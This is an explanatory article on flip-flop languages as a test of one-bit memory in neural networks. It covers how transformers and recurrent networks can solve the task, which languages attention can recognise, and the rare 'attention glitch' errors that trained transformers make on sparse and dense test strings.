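# Flip-flop languages and rare attention glitches in transformers

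## The one-bit memory task

A flip-flop language is an artificial language used to test whether a neural network can store a single bit. Its strings consist of instructions (`w` for write, `r` for read, `i` for ignore), each followed by a 0 or a 1, and the bit after a read must repeat the last bit written. For example, `w 1 i 0 i 0 r` must be followed by 1, because both zeros belong to ignore instructions. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on such strings. The transformers scored perfectly on ordinary test strings but occasionally gave the wrong bit on rarer ones. A small recurrent network made no mistakes on either.

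### The flip-flop automaton

The name comes from electronics, where a flip-flop is a circuit that holds one bit; W. H. Eccles and F. W. Jordan described one in a patent of 1918. The mathematical version is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves from state to state by a fixed rule as inputs arrive. The flip-flop automaton has two states, 0 and 1, and three inputs: σ0 ("write 0"), σ1 ("write 1") and ⊥ ("do nothing"). If q is the current state, the rule δ gives the next one:

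- δ(q, σ0) = 0
- δ(q, σ1) = 1
- δ(q, ⊥) = q

So the inputs σ1, ⊥, ⊥, σ0, ⊥ produce the states 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

Each input is in effect a function from states to states, and two inputs in a row amount to another such function. For the flip-flop, the combination always turns out to be one of the same three. In the multiplication table that Liu and colleagues give, the row is the later input and the column the earlier one:

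| Later input | after σ0 | after σ1 | after ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ0 | σ0 | σ0 | σ0 |
| σ1 | σ1 | σ1 | σ1 |
| ⊥ | σ0 | σ1 | ⊥ |

The rows for σ0 and σ1 are constant because a write sets the bit regardless of its previous value. Writes are therefore irreversible, since the previous value can't be recovered from the new state. Order also matters, since "write 0, write 1" leaves a 1 and "write 1, write 0" leaves a 0.

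A set of operations like this one, which combine associatively and include a "do nothing", is a monoid. The flip-flop monoid is the smallest in which the operations are both irreversible and order-dependent. Two elements would not be enough because one would have to be "do nothing", which gives the same result before or after the other, so order could never matter. A parity counter also stores one bit, but its inputs are "toggle" and "do nothing". A second toggle undoes the first, and the result depends only on the number of toggles, not on their positions in the sequence.

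### From the automaton to a language

Language models learn to predict each token, or unit of text, from the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues express the flip-flop in this form using the five tokens `w`, `r`, `i`, `0` and `1`. A string has an even length T of at least 4, and instructions alternate with bits. The first instruction is always a write, so there is always a stored bit to retrieve, and the last is always a read. For example, `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is a legal string, but `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is not, because the latest write stored a 1 and the read returns a 0.

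A flip-flop language is a probability distribution over strings. The instructions between the first and the last are drawn independently, with fixed probabilities for write, read and ignore. The bits after writes and ignores are fair coin flips, while the bits after reads are determined by the rest of the string.

The notation FFL(p) stands for the version with 512 tokens, hence 256 instructions, in which each free instruction is "ignore" with probability p and the remaining probability splits equally between write and read. The value of p changes the character of the strings a great deal (the last two columns follow by arithmetic from the definition):

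| Language | Write | Read | Ignore | Average reads per string | How often a write comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFL(0.8) | 10% | 10% | 80% | 26 | every 10 instructions |
| FFL(0.98) | 1% | 1% | 98% | 3.5 | every 100 instructions |
| FFL(0.1) | 45% | 45% | 10% | 115 | every 2 or so |

Liu and colleagues train on FFL(0.8) and test on all three languages. Every legal string can occur in FFL(0.8), but some are very rare. For example, the probability that a given stretch of 100 free instructions contains no write is about 1 in 38,000 under FFL(0.8), but more than 1 in 3 under FFL(0.98). Tests on the other two languages are therefore out-of-distribution, meaning that the test strings come from a different distribution than the training strings, here one that makes rare sequences common. The rules of the task stay the same, so a model that had learned them would lose no accuracy.

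Models can be trained on this task in two ways. In the generative or "noisy" mode, the model predicts every next token, as in ordinary language-model training. Many of these tokens are random, so the best it can do on them is reproduce their probabilities. In the deterministic or "clean" mode, only the bits after reads count, which isolates the memory problem. Most of the published results use the clean mode. Liu and colleagues also trained some models in the noisy mode, and these took slightly longer to converge and failed in a similar way.

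In both modes, a model counts as having learned the language only if it gets every read right. This is much stricter than the usual benchmark, where 99.9% accuracy would count as solving the task. The argument for the stricter standard is that errors accumulate when a flip-flop is part of a larger computation. If a component fails once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, a computation that uses it 1,000 times goes wrong almost one time in ten.

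Because the instruction and its bit are separate tokens, a model has to learn that a `w` and the symbol after it belong together, which is unrelated to memory. A purer version feeds σ0, σ1 and ⊥ directly to the network and trains it to output the state at every step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) used a setup of that sort for many different automata. For the flip-flop language, the same team accepted the extra step because the strings can then replace ordinary text in a standard training pipeline. The format also extends easily from two data symbols to n, which takes n + 3 tokens. In smaller experiments the team saw the same failures in both versions, so the extra step does not seem to cause them.

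The data are public on Hugging Face as SynthSeq's *flipflop* dataset, which holds 1.6 million training strings and 16,000 test strings from FFL(0.8), plus 160,000 strings from FFL(0.98) and 4,000 from FFL(0.1). The paper gives the training set as 16 million strings, which is probably a mistake. The dataset card, posted by the account cyrilzhang, also gives 1.6 million, and its total size of about 918 million bytes fits 1.78 million strings of 512 characters. The card includes an open challenge to eliminate the errors without training on the rare strings or using a recurrent architecture.

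### Attention and recurrence

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, only the attention heads carry information from one position to another, so a memory task depends almost entirely on them. A small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own.

From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position j, which gives a score $z_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

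$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The output is the average of the values under these weights. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to later tokens. The weights on the remaining positions are always positive and sum to one. Two tokens with scores of 5 and 0 get weights of about 0.993 and 0.007. A large gap between scores puts nearly all the weight on one token, but softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly 1 when more than one position is unmasked. This is called soft attention. Hard attention is an idealized version that puts weight 1 on the highest score and 0 on everything else.

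Without position information, two `w` tokens at different places would start out as identical vectors with identical keys. Transformers therefore usually add a position encoding, a signal that indicates where each token is in the sequence. The flip-flop task requires both token type and position, because the head has to find the latest write.

A recurrent network reads the tokens one by one and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each step. If $h_t$ is the memory after token t and $u_t$ the vector for that token, the update is

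$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

with the same learned function g at every step. The rule has the same shape as that of an automaton, whose next state depends only on the current state and the current input. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the recurrent network that matters most here.

Recurrent networks are slow because they must take one sequential step per token, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel and needs only as many sequential steps as it has layers. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a transformer with as few as 6 layers may handle thousands of tokens. But transformers lack the step-by-step update that makes a flip-flop trivial for a recurrent network.

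### Why study so small a task

Many ordinary computations contain a flip-flop. In the program `x = 0; y = 1; x = 1; y = 0`, the final value of x depends on the last assignment to x, and the assignments to y are distractors. A parser closing an HTML heading must keep track of whether the open tag was `<h1>` or `<h2>` and skip the paragraphs in between.

Addition is a less obvious case. When a sum is worked from right to left, the two digits in each column determine what happens to the carry. If they add up to 10 or more, the carry into the next column is 1 whatever the incoming carry was, so the column acts as "write 1". If they add up to 8 or less, the carry is 0, which is "write 0". If they add up to 9, the incoming carry passes through, which is "do nothing". In 365 + 637, the rightmost column writes a 1 and the other two pass it on unchanged, so the answer is 1002. A model that answers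 from the leading digit onward, as language models normally do, has to work out this whole chain of carries before it produces its first digit.

A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965 also gives a theoretical reason to study flip-flops. It implies that a cascade of flip-flops, in which each level feeds the next and the depth does not grow with input length, can simulate any finite automaton that involves no cyclic counting, such as tracking parity. Liu and colleagues conclude that robust learning of flip-flops is both necessary for reasoning and sufficient for a wide class of algorithms. The sufficiency claim is correct about what one can build, but it does not show that a network trained on text builds its algorithms this way. The necessity claim holds only for computations that overwrite something, which a parity counter does not do.

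Perhaps the simplest reason to study this task is that attention was designed to retrieve and copy items over long distances, and the flip-flop language requires a single retrieval of one bit. If a transformer fails here, the failure can't be explained by lack of knowledge or an ambiguous question.

### Attention glitches and closed-domain hallucinations

Liu and colleagues coined the term "attention glitch" for wrong answers to reads. They define it more generally as the failure of a trained attention-based network to perform a hard retrieval perfectly, where a hard retrieval fetches exactly one item according to a rule such as "the most recent write". For a network that processes English, this definition leaves open, among other things, what the correct retrieval would have been and which part of the network was responsible for it. For the flip-flop language, the automaton supplies the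 correct answer, and the network as a whole has to produce it. The glitch rate is the share of reads in a fixed test set that the network answers incorrectly. Despite the name, a glitch does not by itself prove that an attention head was at fault.

The paper suggests glitches as a possible cause of some closed-domain hallucinations in language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses that term for cases where a model told to use only a given text makes up information that isn't in it, such as a summary that includes a detail missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident falsehood about the world that isn't tied to a particular reference text, and the flip-flop paper does not address these. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) counts any statement not grounded in the context given in the prompt as a hallucination, while *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language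 Models* (2023) separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which conflict with the source text, from "extrinsic" ones, which can't be verified from the text or outside knowledge.

Liu and colleagues use "closed-domain" broadly, for output that is wrong or made up relative to the context, whether or not it is true of the world. This definition includes wrong reads, which contradict the input string but don't invent anything. They fit the survey's intrinsic category well, but they fit the GPT-4 report's wording rather badly because it covers only additions.

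## How a recurrent network and a transformer can each solve the task exactly

### Overwriting a fixed memory

A recurrent network can solve the flip-flop task the way the automaton does. It keeps the stored bit in its memory, replaces the bit at a write and leaves it alone otherwise. For the pure version of the task, with the inputs σ0, σ1 and ⊥, a memory of one number is enough. Let $u_t$ be −1 for σ0, +1 for σ1 and 0 for ⊥, and let the memory follow

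$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 5u_t)$$

where tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. A write contributes 5 or −5 and the old memory at most 2 in either direction, so after a write the sign of the memory depends only on the write. At a ⊥ the memory feeds back into itself and settles near 0.96 or −0.96, whichever has its current sign. The inputs σ1, ⊥, ⊥, σ0, ⊥ give the values 1.00, 0.96, 0.96, −1.00 and −0.96. Ten thousand further ⊥ inputs would leave the sign as it is, because every step pulls the memory back toward the same value. The length of the gap between a write and a read never enters the calculation.

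The LSTM does the same with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current token and its own previous output. In the form in use today, its memory $m_t$ follows

$$m_t = f_t\, m_{t-1} + a_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is a candidate for the new value, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate $a_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters. At a write the network needs $f_t$ near 0 and $a_t$ near 1, and everywhere else the reverse. A gate never reaches exactly 1 in theory, so the memory can fade a little. With a forget gate of 0.999 and an input gate that lets nothing in, 61% of the stored value is left after 500 tokens, and its sign, which is all the task needs, is intact.

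In the written language, where instructions and bits are separate tokens, the network must also remember whether the last token was a `w`, because it should store the next bit only if it was. Together with the stored bit, this gives four combinations. Liu and colleagues likewise give a four-state automaton for these strings and conclude that a small recurrent network can process them.

State space models, a newer family of recurrent networks whose memory update is linear in the old memory, can also represent the flip-flop at any length, according to *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024). The paper also gives an intuition for why the task is harder for attention. A head adds up the tokens it attends to, and their order doesn't change the sum, so the head can pick out the last write only if its attention weights depend strongly on position.

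### Finding the last write with two layers of attention

A transformer has no running memory, so it must look up the last write again at every read. Proposition 2 of the flip-flop paper shows that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can do this in the clean mode, where only the bits after reads count.

The construction represents each token by seven numbers. Two distinguish `w` from the other instructions, two indicate whether the token is a 0 or a 1, one is always 1, and one holds the position t divided by the string length T. The seventh starts at zero, and layer 1 stores a flag in it.

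Layer 1 has to mark the bits that belong to writes. The score that any position gives to an earlier position j, or to itself, is

$$\frac{c}{T}\left(j + \tfrac{3}{2}\,[x_j = \mathtt{w}]\right)$$

where the bracket is 1 if token j is a `w` and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant that scales all the scores. Later positions score higher, and a `w` gets a bonus worth one and a half positions. The bonus lets a `w` beat the token right after it but not the token two places after it. A bit that follows a `w` therefore attends to that `w`, while every other token attends to itself. The head copies the `w` marker from the position it attends to, which puts a flag of 1 on each `w` and on the bit after it, and 0 on everything else.

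In layer 2, the score for position j is

$$c\left(\text{flag}_j + \frac{j}{T}\right)$$

A flag adds 1 to a token's attention score, and the position term always differs by less than 1 between tokens, so a flagged token always scores higher than an unflagged one. Among flagged tokens, the latest scores highest, and that is the last bit written. The head copies the number that indicates whether this token is a 1, and the feed-forward network rounds the result to 0 or 1.

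Take the string `w 1 i 0 i 1 r`, which must continue with a 1, so that T = 8. At the read, layer 2 produces these scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `w` | `1` | `i` | `0` | `i` | `1` | `r` |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, in units of c | 1.125 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Position 2 wins, and the answer is 1. The read has the highest score of the unflagged tokens, 0.875, because it comes last. In the string `w 1 i 0 w 0 r`, positions 5 and 6 also have flags, so position 6 wins with 1.75 and the answer is 0.

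For the pure task, a network can skip layer 1 because each write is a single token that already contains its bit, so one layer with one head is enough.

### How large the scores must be

The argument so far assumes hard attention. A real transformer uses softmax, and the gap between the top two scores in layer 2 is small. In the example, position 2 scores 0.125c higher than position 1, and in general two flagged neighbours differ by only c/T. The smallest gap in layer 1 is half that, c/(2T).

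In the example, softmax with c = 1 gives position 2 only 22% of the weight. The head outputs the total weight on tokens that are a 1, which is 0.35, and the feed-forward network would round this to 0, the wrong answer. With c = 8, the weight on position 2 rises to 69% and the answer is right. With c = 8 ln 8, or about 16.6, the weight is 89%.

To see how c has to grow with the length, suppose that each of the other positions trails the winner by at least c/T. Each then has at most $e^{-c/T}$ times the winner's weight, and all of them together at most

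$$(T-1)\,e^{-c/T}$$

times the winner's weight. Keeping this below a small number δ takes a c of about T ln(T/δ), which is where the order of T log T in the proposition comes from. For T = 512 and δ = 1%, c is about 5,550. This bound is somewhat pessimistic, because most positions trail by much more than c/T. Adding up the actual scores in layer 2 shows that a c of about 4.6T, or 2,400, would already keep the stray weight near 1%. But c has to grow at least in proportion to the length, since otherwise the nearest flagged neighbour keeps a fair share of the weight.

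Proposition 2 therefore describes a family of networks, one for each maximum length, whose weights grow with that length. The one-number recurrent network above works for every length with the weights 2 and 5.

### Other correct solutions

Attending to the latest write is the most natural solution, but other attention patterns give the same answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a head could spread its weight evenly over every write that stored the same bit as the latest one. If the state is 1, all the σ1 tokens carry the same value, so their average equals that value.

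Liu and colleagues give no weights for this pattern, and a head in the first layer can't produce it. At the final ⊥, the read-out should be 1 for σ0 σ1 σ1 ⊥ and 0 for σ0 σ1 σ0 ⊥. In the first string the head would have to put weight on the σ1 in position 2 and none on the σ0 in position 1, and in the second string it would have to do the opposite. But a first-layer score depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions, which are the same in both strings. The pattern is possible only if an earlier layer has already worked out the answer, or most of it. A network with many layers may well contain such a head, which would then confirm or amplify the earlier result.

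A network can also copy the bit from an earlier read, because the next read needs the same bit again as long as no write has come in between. In `w 1 i 0 r 1 i 0 r`, the answer is available at position 2 and again at position 6. The general rule is to copy the latest bit that follows either a `w` or an `r`. The Proposition 2 network needs only a small change for this, which is to flag the bits after `w` and `r` but not the instructions themselves. (If the final `r` had a flag, it would win every comparison and the head would copy from a token that holds no bit.)

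Copying from reads as well as writes halves the typical distance. In FFL(0.8), a write comes every 10 instructions on average, and a read or write comes every 5. When Liu and colleagues sort errors by dependency length, they also count the ignore instructions since the last read or write. The shortcut is safe on the test strings because they contain the correct bit after every earlier read. It would be less safe for a model that generates its own string, where one wrong answer could be copied into all the reads up to the next write. This shortcut isn't available in the same form in the pure task, because the states are outputs and never appear among the input tokens.

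### Which languages attention can recognise

Proposition 2 gives a construction for one task. Researchers have also studied the more general question of which formal languages, or sets of strings, a given type of transformer can recognise for strings of any length.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies hard-attention transformers with no position encoding. Each position attends to exactly one other position on one side of it, and a fixed rule breaks ties toward the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Such languages can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation (any number of repetitions).

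The flip-flop belongs to this class. The strings that leave it in state 1 consist of anything at all, then a σ1, then only ⊥ symbols. "Only ⊥ symbols" can be expressed without repetition as the complement of "contains a σ0 or a σ1 somewhere", and "anything at all" is the complement of the empty set. Equivalently, a language is in the class exactly when no input string makes its automaton cycle through several states. Every string of flip-flop inputs either sets the state to a constant or leaves it alone, so there is no cycle. A parity counter fails this test because its toggle swaps the two states.

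The proof by Yang and colleagues also shows how attention can track the state of any automaton whose inputs all either reset the state or do nothing. It only needs to attend to the closest earlier position with a reset symbol and read off the new state there. If there is none, the automaton is still in its starting state. For the flip-flop, layer 2 does this lookup. All writes score equally, and the rightmost-tie rule, used in place of a position term, picks the last one.

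The paper handles other star-free languages through linear temporal logic, which describes strings with operators such as "since". The flip-flop is in state 1 exactly when no σ0 has occurred since some σ1. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), summarizing older results, notes that "since" alone can define every star-free language. Yang and colleagues compute "A since B" by attending to the rightmost earlier position where A fails or B holds, and checking whether B holds there. This is a flip-flop lookup in which B writes a 1 and a failure of A without B writes a 0. A hard-attention transformer for any star-free language can therefore consist of flip-flops stacked in layers, much like the cascades of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem.

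In standard transformers, unlike in this model, a position can also attend to itself. Yang and colleagues show that this reduces the class to star-free languages in which doubling a symbol makes no difference. The pure flip-flop is still in the class, because two identical writes in a row have the same effect as one.

The tie-breaking rule matters more. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that hard attention restricted to earlier positions is strictly weaker when it breaks ties to the left than when it breaks them to the right. The leftward version can no longer find the latest write. It is exactly as powerful as the soft attention that Li and Cotterell (2025) studied in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, which uses softmax with a fixed number of bits per number and no position encoding. Such transformers recognise only languages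 whose automaton never returns to a state once it has left it. This excludes the flip-flop language, because its automaton goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

An automaton that never returns to a state it has left can track a bit that changes at most k times by moving through a row of k + 1 states, advancing one state at each change. A transformer of this type could therefore handle strings with few changes, but no single one could handle strings with any number of changes.

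This does not contradict Proposition 2, which relies on a position encoding and allows a different c for each length. Jerad and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why trained transformers struggle with the flip-flop language. This explanation is suggestive at best, because the theorem does not rule out success by transformers with position encodings or on strings of bounded length. The canonical models in the experiments used position encodings, and their test strings were no longer than their training strings. Li and Cotterell, however, found that their theory predicted how trained models behaved when the test strings were longer than the training strings. Transformers reached 100% accuracy on every language within the class and made errors on every language outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

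### From a possible solution to a learned one

A proof that suitable weights exist does not imply that training will find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with as few as two layers, and some failed to converge even on ordinary strings. This happened even though the models had at least 2 heads per layer and a width of 128, while the construction uses 1 head and a width of 7.

Training also does little to favor an exact solution over one that is nearly always right. Suppose a network finds the last write only if it is among the preceding 64 instructions. Under FFL(0.8), the chance that none of those 64 is a write is 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850, and even then a guess is right half the time. This flaw adds very little to the training loss, but under FFL(0.98) the last write would fall outside the window for more than half of the reads late in a string.

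Recurrent models can have the same problem. State space models can in principle solve the task at any length, but Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, found errors when testing small versions of Mamba-2, a state space model, on strings longer than those used in training. The models were trained on flip-flop strings of up to 50 tokens and reached 100% accuracy at those lengths. On strings of 51 to 100 tokens, the one-layer model got 96.25% right and the two-layer model 99.05%.

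Zhou then added an "undo" instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. The two-layer model got 98.55% of ordinary test strings right, but only 41.10% of strings with ten undos in a row, which is worse than guessing. Zhou's tests suggest that the model takes a shortcut, flipping the current bit instead of retrieving the older one. The two methods give the same answer whenever the cancelled write had changed the bit, and isolated undos dominated the training data. The result comes from a single preprint with very small models, and Zhou concedes that the theorem behind the claim that two layers are enough may not apply to Mamba-2. If it doesn't, the model would be failing on undos because it lacks the capacity to handle them. Errors on the standard task are harder to explain that way, because that task only requires each write to replace the stored bit.

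## How often trained transformers err, and on which sequences

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers on flip-flop strings to test whether training produces an exact solution. Many of the runs tried ways to reduce errors. The baseline runs, which used standard transformers and common training settings, show how irregular the errors are and on which strings they occur.

### The training runs

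Every baseline run trained on strings from FFL(0.8) in the clean mode. A run lasted 10,000 steps, each with 16 newly generated strings of 512 tokens, for a total of 160,000 strings, or 81.9 million tokens. About 4.2 million of those tokens were reads. AdamW adjusted the weights after each step, with a learning rate that rose from zero to 0.0003 over the first 50 steps and then fell linearly to zero by the end of the run.

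The networks had 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers, a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer. The combinations give 64 sizes, the largest with 101 million parameters. The canonical baseline had 6 layers, a width of 512, 8 heads per layer and 19 million parameters. That is small for a language model but large for a task that a transformer with two layers and a width of 7 can solve.

Each run's initial weights and training strings are random. To measure the effect of this randomness, the team trained the canonical baseline 500 times. One run took about 10 minutes on a single GPU, so all 500 took around 80 GPU-hours.

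### Three test sets

After training, the networks answered the reads in three fixed sets of strings:

| Test set | Language | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FFL(0.8) | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | FFL(0.98) | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | FFL(0.1) | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The sparse set needs many more strings than the dense set because a sparse string has only 3.5 reads on average, compared with 115 for a dense one. (The paper's main text gives more than 300,000 sparse sequences, but this is probably the number of reads, since the appendix gives 100,000 sequences and the definition of FFL(0.98) implies about 354,000 reads for that many.) Every run was tested on the same strings, so differences between runs can't come from one having an easier test.

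The team also tested each network every 100 training steps, using the ordinary set and the first 1% of the sparse set (1,000 strings with about 3,500 reads). The sparse error from these tests is only a rough estimate, because one wrong answer changes it by 0.03 percentage points.

### How rare the test strings are in training

The features that make the test strings hard almost never occur under FFL(0.8). Liu and colleagues don't give these probabilities, but the figures below follow by arithmetic from the definitions of the languages.

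The chance that 100 free instructions contain no write is 0.9^100 under FFL(0.8) and 0.99^100 under FFL(0.98).

A network that copies the bit from an earlier read has an easier task, and its hard case is a stretch of only ignore instructions. The probability that 100 consecutive instructions are all ignores is 0.8^100 under FFL(0.8) and 0.98^100 under FFL(0.98). Dense strings are unusual in the opposite way, because they contain long runs of writes and reads with no ignores in between.

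| Stretch | Chance under FFL(0.8) | Chance under the test language |
|---|---|---|
| 100 instructions without a write | 0.00003 | 0.37 in FFL(0.98) |
| 100 instructions without a write or a read | 0.0000000002 | 0.13 in FFL(0.98) |
| 10 instructions without an ignore | 0.0000001 | 0.35 in FFL(0.1) |

Learning depends on how many such cases appear in a whole training run. Of the 4.2 million reads in a run, about 70 come after 100 or more instructions without a write, compared with about 93,000 of the 354,000 reads in the sparse test set. For gaps of 140 instructions or more, the expected number in a training run is below one, while the sparse set has about 52,000. Fewer than one training run in a thousand would contain a read that follows 100 instructions with no writes or reads, and the sparse set has about 34,000 of those.

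Dense strings are even further from the training data. A training string contains 26 writes on average, and most training runs would include no string with more than 50. A dense string has about 115. Practically every dense test string has more competing writes than any string the network trained on.

By the same arithmetic, the ordinary test set's 26,508 reads include, on average, fewer than one that comes after 100 or more instructions without a write. A network that guessed at random on all such reads would probably still get a perfect score on this test set.

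### What the transformers got wrong

On the ordinary set, the final error was exactly zero in all but a few runs. Those few had not converged, because either the network had only two layers or the training settings were badly chosen.

Most runs made errors on the sparse and dense sets. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a long, irregular tail. Some runs succeeded on the rare strings and others didn't, even with the same network, training settings and score on the ordinary set. The paper plots the error rates of the 500 baseline runs on logarithmic axes that extend down to 1 in 100,000, marking the minimum, quartiles and maximum. The text gives no single typical rate, and one would not describe the runs well because they vary so much.

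To separate the effects of initial weights and training data, Liu and colleagues trained the canonical baseline 25 times, once for each combination of five sets of initial weights and five sequences of training strings. Changing either one alone changed the training curve and the error on the sparse strings. The team could not tell from these runs which of the two matters more, and they did not investigate further.

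Within a single training run, the error on sparse strings also rose and fell from one check to the next, even when the error on ordinary strings stayed flat. Every check used the same 1,000 sparse strings, so these changes came from the network itself. Two versions of a network saved a few hundred steps apart can both score perfectly on ordinary strings and still have different glitch rates, so the ordinary score doesn't help in deciding when to stop training.

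The detailed comparison in the paper's appendix shows no monotonic relationship between errors on rare strings and the number of layers, the width or the number of heads. Neither very large nor very small networks had markedly different glitch rates. The main text, however, lists larger networks among the things that help, along with more data and longer training.

### Long gaps, short gaps and larger memories

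The trained transformers became less accurate as the distance to the stored bit grew, but distance can't explain all their errors. They also erred on dense strings, where the last write is nearly always a few instructions away. A network that could look back only 140 instructions, about the longest gap in its training data, and guessed beyond that would get about 7% of the reads in the sparse set wrong and none in the dense set.

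Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about any model that uses only the last n tokens. If n is much smaller than the typical gap, such a model can do little better than guess on sparse strings. But the transformers answered most of these reads correctly, including many with very long gaps. So they have some way of using distant tokens, but it sometimes fails, including at close range.

For one canonical baseline network, the team also plotted how many ignore instructions separated each wrong answer from the last read or write. The wrong answers were spread over many gap lengths, but the plot combines the sparse and dense sets. In a dense string, the expected number of ignore instructions since the last read or write is only 0.11, so nearly all errors from that set have a gap close to zero, while the long gaps come from sparse strings. The combined plot would therefore show a wide range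 of gaps even if the gaps within each set varied much less. It also counts errors without dividing by the number of reads at each gap length, so it doesn't show how the risk of an error changes with distance.

Transformers also made errors when the memory had to hold more than one bit. With sets of 4 to 256 data symbols instead of two, the errors remained and in most cases became more frequent. Part of the increase may come from guessing, since a blind guess is wrong half the time with 2 symbols and 99.6% of the time with 256.

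### The LSTM comparison

The recurrent network in the comparison was a one-layer LSTM with a memory width of 128. It had 133,000 parameters, less than 1% as many as the canonical baseline. It trained for only 500 steps with the same optimizer settings, seeing 8,000 strings, a twentieth of the number each transformer received. In all 100 runs, the trained network made no errors on the rare strings.

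By the same arithmetic as above, the LSTM's 8,000 training strings from FFL(0.8) contain only three or four reads that follow 100 or more instructions without a write. The LSTM still answered all 93,000 or so such reads in the sparse set correctly. This fits the recurrent solution, in which the number of instructions since the last write doesn't matter. A transformer that looks up the last write, by contrast, has to compare positions that may be much further apart than in training.

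The transformers were larger than the LSTM and trained on more data. The LSTM's small size does not seem to explain its success. In smaller experiments, the team tried LSTMs with up to four layers and widths of up to 8,192, and these also made no errors on rare strings.

The result covers a limited range of distances, since at most 254 instructions can separate a write from a read in a string of 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that recurrent models might fail at extremely long dependencies. Zhou found the Mamba-2 errors on strings longer than those in training, whereas the LSTM was trained and tested on strings of the same length.

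### What a count of zero errors proves

A test with zero errors doesn't show that a network never errs, but it does limit how often it can err. The limit is again simple arithmetic and does not come from the paper. If a network answers each read wrongly with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of no error in n reads is

$$(1-e)^n \approx e_0^{-en}$$

where $e_0$ ≈ 2.718 is the base of the natural logarithm. This chance falls to 5% when en is about 3. So if a network makes no errors in n independent reads, one can say with 95% confidence that its glitch rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

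Reads in the same string are not independent, since several may depend on the same write. A more careful version counts strings instead of reads, because strings are independent draws, and puts an upper limit on the share of strings with at least one wrong read.

| Test set | Limit on the glitch rate after zero errors | Limit on the share of spoiled strings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.011% | 0.3% |
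| Sparse | 0.00085% | 0.003% |
| Dense | 0.00087% | 0.1% |

Judged by the number of reads, the ordinary set is about 13 times less informative than the other two. A transformer with a perfect ordinary score could still get one read in 10,000 wrong on the kind of strings it trained on. The dataset that SynthSeq released would allow a sharper test, since it has 16,000 ordinary strings and the experiment used 1,000. A perfect score on all of them would lower the upper limit on the glitch rate to about 0.0007%.

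The quick checks during training are much coarser. Zero errors on about 3,500 sparse reads only shows that the glitch rate is below roughly 0.08%, a limit a hundred times looser than the one from the full sparse set. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* used a similarly coarse check for the state space model Mamba, with about 1,000 samples from each test set per evaluation. A perfect score on such a check is weaker evidence than one in the final tests of the 2023 study.

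These limits apply to one trained network, not to other runs of the same design. For the LSTM, a separate limit applies across runs. If 100 out of 100 independent runs succeed, the share of runs that would fail is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

The rule of three also fails when someone trains many networks and picks one that made no errors. Suppose all 500 baseline runs had a true glitch rate of 3/n. About 5% of them, or 25 networks, would pass the test without an error. Anyone who chose one of these and applied the rule would be too confident in it. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of strings would solve this problem.

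### Errors per read and errors per string

Liu and colleagues count errors per read. Other researchers count a whole string as wrong if any read in it is wrong, which gives very different numbers for the same network. With n reads in a string and independent errors at rate e, the share of spoiled strings is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

By this arithmetic, a glitch rate of 0.1% spoils about 0.35% of sparse strings, which average 3.5 reads, 2.6% of ordinary strings, and 11% of dense strings, which average 115 reads. If the errors cluster in a few strings, the share of spoiled strings is smaller. Inferring the glitch rate from the share of spoiled strings therefore requires an assumption about how the errors cluster.

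The conversion matters for an independent test by Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, which counts whole strings. The team trained small transformers with 4 layers, 4 heads and a width of 256 on the flip-flop task, four times for each design. Several designs used standard attention and differed only in the position encoding. One had no explicit encoding, so that only the causal mask gave it information about order. Another learned a separate vector for each position, and a third learned a bonus or penalty for each distance between two tokens. The fourth used the rotary encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The table gives the percentage of strings with every read correct, with the spread over the four runs:

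| Position encoding | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.97 ± 0.1 | 0.15 ± 0.0 |
| Learned per position | 100 | 90.61 ± 5.64 | 27.38 ± 13.1 |
| Learned per distance | 100 | 70.48 ± 10.92 | 41.2 ± 47.29 |
| Rotary | 100 | 72.82 ± 1.27 | 100 ± 0.0 |

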